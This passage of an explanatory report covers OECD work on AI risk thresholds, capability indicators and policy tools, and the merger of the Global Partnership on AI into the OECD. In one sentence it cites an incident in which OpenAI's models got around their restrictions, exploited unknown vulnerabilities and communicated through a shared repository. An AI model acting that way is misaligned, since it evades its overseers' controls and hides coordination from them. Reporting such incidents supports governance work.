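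The report helps governments decide what to prepare for, but it does not estimate how likely each outcome is. It also does not specify when a system is dangerous enough to require action. The OECD held a public consultation on such risk thresholds in the summer of 2024.

A threshold can be based on computing power, capability or risk. Regulators can measure the computing power used in training fairly easily, but it is an imperfect guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less of it. A capability threshold applies when a model can do something specific, such as help an amateur build a weapon. This is closer to the concern but requires reliable tests. A risk threshold, based on the probability and severity of harm, is the most direct and the hardest to apply.

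The consultation did not set a threshold, and doing so remains difficult. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a blog post from December 2026, says that officials often cannot estimate probability or severity with confidence, because there is little historical evidence and a model's behaviour in tests does not always predict its behaviour after release. The post describes a guide in which three researchers propose that governments concentrate on reducing vulnerabilities and limiting the spread of harm. This advice is useful to governments, but it doesn't help a developer decide when to stop. For now, companies set their own thresholds in the Hiroshima reports.

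Capability thresholds also need a way to describe what AI can do. In June 2025 the OECD published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which compare AI with human abilities on nine scales. Each scale has five levels, and level 5 represents the full range of human ability. The ratings reflected systems available in late 2024:

| Level | Scales |
|---|---|
| 3 | Language; creativity; knowledge, learning and memory; vision |
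| 2 | Social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; robotic intelligence |

Some of these ratings are badly out of date. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models found ways around their restrictions, exploited unknown vulnerabilities and communicated through a shared software repository, which is hard to reconcile with a level 2 rating for problem solving. The scales may still be useful, because policymakers can understand them without following dozens of technical benchmarks. But officials who plan using the 2025 ratings would underestimate current systems.

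### Other tools and papers

The OECD has also produced more general guidance:

| Output | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for classifying AI systems | 2022 | Describe a system by the people it affects, its economic setting, its data, its model and its task |
| Paper on environmental impact | 2022 | Improve measurement of the resources AI computing uses |
| Catalogue of Tools and Metrics | 2023 | Help organisations find ways to test and manage AI |
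| Paper on accountability | 2023 | Explain how to manage risks throughout a system's life |
| Paper on compute | 2023 | Help governments plan national computing capacity |
| Paper on privacy | 2024 | Bring AI and privacy policy closer together |
| Paper on scraped data | 2025 | Examine intellectual property issues in training on material copied from the web |
| Paper on open-weight models | 2025 | Weigh the benefits and risks of models that anyone can download |
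| AI Policy Toolkit | 2026 | Help governments map their policies, set priorities and find examples |

The classification framework has the clearest record of use. In its 2023 risk guidance, NIST adapted the framework's dimensions for a diagram of the AI life cycle and added testing and evaluation throughout. The revised Hiroshima questionnaire links to the catalogue, so companies can cite tools they use and contribute new ones. The toolkit is too new to judge, and the influence of the individual papers is harder to trace.

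These outputs also differ in authority. Government delegates approved the classification framework and the incident definitions before publication. According to the OECD, the toolkit, the expansion of the catalogue and the revision of the Hiroshima framework are part of an agreed GPAI work programme. The posts about the 2026 company reports were published under their authors' names, with a disclaimer that the opinions are not necessarily those of the OECD, GPAI or their members.

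## Why did the Global Partnership on AI merge with the OECD, and who decides now?

GPAI's members now approve the work programme behind several of these tools. GPAI began as a Canadian and French plan for an expert panel on AI. The two countries wanted it to be independent, but the OECD provided its secretariat from the start. GPAI merged with the OECD after members could not agree on how to continue that arrangement. Officials from all 46 member countries and the EU now make the main decisions in the GPAI Plenary, under OECD rules and with mostly OECD funding.

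### A climate panel for AI

During its G7 presidency in 2018, Canada proposed an International Panel on AI modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body in which scientists assess climate research for governments. France took over the presidency in 2019 and brought the plan to the leaders' summit in Biarritz, where every G7 country except the United States supported it. Much of this history comes from Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), which dates both presidencies a year too early.

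According to Brookings, Canada and France saw the panel as a check on the American pro-market approach to AI. The United States joined in 2020, partly to shape the project and partly to build a coalition to isolate China. The word "panel" was dropped from the name because the Trump administration wanted no association with climate change. American officials also supported putting the secretariat at the OECD and basing the partnership on the OECD AI Principles, which tied GPAI to the OECD long before anyone proposed a merger.

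GPAI started on 15 June 2020 with 14 countries and the EU, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). The founders included India and Singapore, which are not OECD members. Experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Two expert centres, CEIMIA in Montreal and the research institute Inria in Paris, supported them. Japan later added a third centre in Tokyo. By 2024 GPAI had 29 members, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal.

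### Control, money and mission

Brookings calls this growth GPAI's clearest success and blames the partnership's troubles on the way Canada and France designed it. Their centres organised the working groups, so those two governments oversaw all the substantive work. Other members felt little ownership of it, and outside organisations, including the OECD, had no clear way to contribute.

The design also made it hard to raise money. Governments can fund an international organisation fairly easily, but find it nearly impossible to fund another government's centre. GPAI had also attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. The resulting uncertainty about funding led to frequent staff turnover.

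Brookings considers the dispute over the mission of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) its most fundamental problem. Experts joined expecting to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere and that GPAI should build practical tools to carry it out. The confusion frustrated the experts and left GPAI with few useful outputs. Meanwhile, the OECD's own experts were producing definitions and frameworks that governments could use.

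The article deserves some caution because it appeared two months after the merger's announcement and confidently predicted that the OECD would fix these problems. Of its claims, the one about funding has the most support in GPAI's own documents. GPAI's concept note on the merger put a member's contribution to the secretariat at €54,000. If all 29 members paid that each year, they would contribute about €1.6 million in total. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. The comparison is rough because the host countries funded the expert centres separately.

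The evidence that the two founders, Canada and France, controlled GPAI is more mixed. In March 2024 members asked for a plan with inclusive representation and operations that served the membership, which fits the complaint about the founders. But India was already chairing GPAI, and members elected Serbia to follow it. Canada and France probably had more control over the projects than over the meetings.

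Members also seem to have disagreed about whether GPAI's independence was a problem. In December 2023 ministers promised to strengthen its "unique and independent identity". GPAI (2024) repeated that promise in its New Delhi declaration, which also announced the merger.

### How members chose the OECD

An agreement between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Members spent part of that year negotiating a replacement but failed to agree, for reasons the concept note does not explain. Members then supported a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, while they looked for a permanent solution.

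A working group that began with 18 members met five times between January and May 2024. It put two options to GPAI's Executive Council:

- keep GPAI's existing governance, with a secretariat outside the OECD;
- create a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name.

The Executive Council chose the joint body on 7 March. A separate GPAI would have kept more of its independence, but its members would have had less than four months to find a new home for the secretariat. The joint body was also expected to cost less, since GPAI and the OECD would no longer need overlapping staff.

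Members were still settling details of the merger in June. On 4 June the Executive Council asked for a clearer account of the expert centres' role. One member then asked for more on equal footing and oversight of the budget, which suggests that some of the worry about control had shifted from the founders to the OECD. The Executive Council approved the final text on 26 June, four days before the hosting arrangement was due to end. It gave ministers two days to comment and counted silence as approval.

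Ministers announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July. The merged body began with 44 countries, according to the OECD (2024). These were the 38 OECD members and six others: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. About 16 of the OECD members had never joined GPAI.

### The Plenary, the Steering Group and the Council

The concept note divides the work among three bodies:

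| Body | Who takes part | What it does | How often it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI Council | Ministers from all members | Gives high-level direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions | Once a year, though members can change this |
| GPAI Plenary | Officials from all members | Approves the work programme, budget and publications, and admits new members | At least twice a year |
| GPAI Steering Group | Interested member countries, the EU, stakeholder bodies, the expert centres and the co-chairs of expert groups | Prepares proposals but cannot decide | About once a month |

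The Plenary has most of the formal power. It decides by consensus, either at a meeting or in writing between meetings. Each year it chooses the next year's chair or co-chairs, who lead all three bodies.

The Steering Group has influence because it meets often and prepares the Plenary's agenda. Everyone on it, including business, trade unions and the expert centres, can propose a project. A proposal that doesn't win support there may never reach the governments that could approve it.

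These bodies sit above a single expert community, which combines ONE AI with GPAI's former expert group. It has more than 500 members, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. The OECD Secretariat coordinates their work and carries out the programme that the Plenary approves.

### Where the working party fits

The working party had a large role in GPAI's transition but does not run it. Its Slovak chair co-led the Plenary with India for the rest of 2024, and the members of its Bureau and the five countries on GPAI's old steering committee held temporary seats on the Steering Group. Since 2025 the Plenary has been free to choose its own leaders, who for 2026 are Korea and Singapore.

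The working party still works for the OECD's Digital Policy Committee, while GPAI has a separate work programme. The OECD prepared its 2026 AI Index under the working party, and delegates discussed drafts there and in the committee. The working party also helps monitor the Principles.

In practice, the working party and GPAI overlap heavily. Every OECD country belongs to both, and the same Secretariat serves them. Brookings expected the working party to take part in GPAI's discussions, giving GPAI's work a direct route into OECD recommendations. Officials who attend both groups' meetings may know how the work is divided, but the OECD's public descriptions do not make this clear. On its page about the working party, the OECD still treats GPAI as an outside initiative, and its page about GPAI does not mention the working party.

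### How equal is equal footing?

Under the concept note, there will be "no distinctions or disparities between members in any aspect of the ..." of the merged body. India has the same right as France to speak, and to propose or block decisions, in the Plenary. The OECD was also arranging for citizens of every GPAI member to be eligible for jobs in the Secretariat, which drafts most of the documents.

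The annual fee for countries outside the OECD also fell, from €54,000 to €20,000, and those that already took part in the working party do not pay twice. OECD members pay through their normal contributions to the organisation.

This makes GPAI's income more stable but also makes GPAI dependent on the OECD. The eight current members outside the OECD would together pay only €160,000 a year, which would not support much of a secretariat. The Plenary approves GPAI's budget, but that budget then becomes part of the overall OECD budget, on which those eight countries cannot vote. GPAI can choose its own working methods but must follow the OECD's rules of procedure.

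The Principles create a similar imbalance. GPAI bases its work on them, and a country must now adhere to the Recommendation to join GPAI, but only the OECD Council can change the Recommendation's text. Brazil or India could therefore block a GPAI report but not a revision of the principles it is based on.

Equal footing still lets any government stop a project or a report in the Plenary. But the OECD's own members could cut GPAI's funding or rewrite its founding text without the consent of GPAI's other members. They have little reason to do so while they want GPAI to grow.

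### What happened to the experts' projects

The merger also reduced experts' freedom to act independently under the GPAI name. An expert centre can propose a project for the official programme, but it needs the Plenary's approval to publish the results as GPAI work. For a project outside the programme, the centre must notify the members and give them three weeks to comment. The project then carries a separate "associated" brand and gets no money from GPAI's budget.

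GPAI has used both routes. For the official programme, the Tokyo centre and the OECD Secretariat are studying how organisations use AI agents. In November 2025, the centre presented its plan to collect practical examples, according to the *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025) by NICT, the Japanese research institute that hosts the centre. By June 2026, the centre had interviewed companies and other organisations in several countries and presented its analysis to the Plenary, according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Centre’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026).

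The associated projects include work on multilingual AI, a programme for student communities and a series of innovation workshops. Montreal, Paris and Tokyo hosted the first three workshops. The fourth took place in Rio de Janeiro in May 2026, according to NICT's *Results of the Rio de Janeiro Innovation Workshop* (2026), and was the first outside the centres' home cities.

The separate brand lets experts publish a finding without first getting every government to agree to it. Much of GPAI's applied work still depends on a few governments, as it did before the merger, because Canada, France and Japan fund the three centres. The concept note included no plans for new centres, although other members can nominate national AI institutes to take part.

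The merger probably helps experts who want to influence policy, since their work can now reach the officials who write OECD guidance. But it moves further away from the IPCC-like body that some had hoped for, because governments choose the official programme and must approve its results.

### Councils and declarations since 2024

The merged body held its first Plenary on 12 and 13 November 2024 and its first regular Council meeting in Belgrade on 4 December. In the declaration from that meeting, GPAI (2024) confirmed that its official name would remain GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

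Adding members made GPAI more representative, but under consensus it also gave more governments the power to remove wording. In Belgrade, a participant suggested mentioning UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, a UN standard. The chair left it out because the members were "not fully aligned", according to the meeting record from GPAI (2025). Five months earlier, ministers at New Delhi had reaffirmed their commitment to the Recommendation.

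Slovakia planned to host the next Council in Bratislava on 25 and 26 November 2025. Ministers were to adopt a "Bratislava Declaration", according to the Council of the European Union's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2025). The meeting apparently did not happen as planned. Bratislava hosted an AI forum that week, but its main events were a high-level AI summit and two meetings on education, according to Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* contains no Council declaration after Belgrade.

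Ministers met informally in Paris on 9 February 2025, just before the AI Action Summit there. France also invited 20 other states, according to Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*.

The Council next met formally in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit. Its statement summarising the discussion praised the merger and set out priorities such as AI agents, agriculture and better data on computing capacity. According to GPAI (2026), ministers highlighted the "important bridges" the partnership had built between research and policy. Ministers have an interest in praising their own partnership, and the statement gives no example of a policy that changed as a result.

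The missed year probably did little damage to routine work, since the Plenary met in both June and November 2025. But it does show a weakness in the Council's funding, because GPAI's regular budget does not cover Council meetings and each one depends on a government willing to pay for it. Holding the meeting alongside a large AI summit makes this easier, since many of the ministers are already there.

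### Malta, Saudi Arabia and the shared-values test

The February 2026 Council also welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia, the first countries to join since the merger. A candidate must meet three conditions:

- adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI;
- show a "proactive role in advancing responsible AI, grounded in human rights", at home and abroad;
- show that it can nominate knowledgeable experts.

The Secretariat first examines a country's expression of interest and may then invite a full application, which goes to all members. The country joins only if the members reach consensus.

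Saudi Arabia's admission raises doubts about how strictly members apply these conditions. The country is an absolute monarchy, but the Recommendation calls for respect for democratic values as well as human rights. Members may have judged its AI policies separately from its political system, or decided that having it as a member was worth the compromise. Either way, no member objected strongly enough to block its admission.

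A reasonable argument for admitting such countries is that Saudi Arabia is investing heavily in AI, and a body limited to established democracies would have little influence over how AI is used in much of the world. But Brookings argued that small groups work quickly because their members are like-minded, and each such admission weakens that advantage.

GPAI has also expanded more slowly, and with less diversity, than it hoped. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *L’intelligence artificielle* (2025), seven countries expressed interest in joining at the Paris meeting in February 2025: Cambodia, Croatia, Kazakhstan, Malta, Morocco, Romania and Rwanda. Of these, only Malta appears on the OECD's current list of members. Both newcomers are rich, although the New Delhi declaration had put particular emphasis on low- and middle-income countries.

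### GPAI beside the UN, the AI summits and China

GPAI's members have more in common than the UN's do, but GPAI does not represent the whole world, because China and most African countries are not members. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a separate dialogue on AI governance open to all UN member states. The panel is closer to what Canada proposed in 2018 than GPAI is today.

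The two can still complement each other. UN experts can assess the evidence for every government, while GPAI's members use OECD staff and data to develop detailed guidance. But they risk duplicating work, a particular problem for small countries that have to send the same few officials to every meeting. UNESCO already takes part in GPAI as an observer, although the dispute in Belgrade shows that not all members want closer ties.

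The AI summits attract heads of government and company executives, and their declarations can win support across political divides that GPAI has not bridged. China and India were among the 64 countries and organisations that endorsed the Paris summit's declaration in 2025, according to the French Foreign Ministry. But the host and priorities change each time, while GPAI has a permanent secretariat that can keep working on a subject after a summit ends.

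Some of that work already contributes to the international AI summits. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* presents four scenarios that contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review that grew out of the first summit. GPAI's ministers also wanted the OECD's catalogue of AI tools to support a shared collection planned for the New Delhi summit. Switzerland, a GPAI member, has offered to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary*.

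China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. The organization could appeal to developing countries that want access to AI technology and have no say over the OECD's rules. For a €20,000 fee, GPAI can offer these countries policy advice, contacts and an equal voice in the Plenary, but not computing power.
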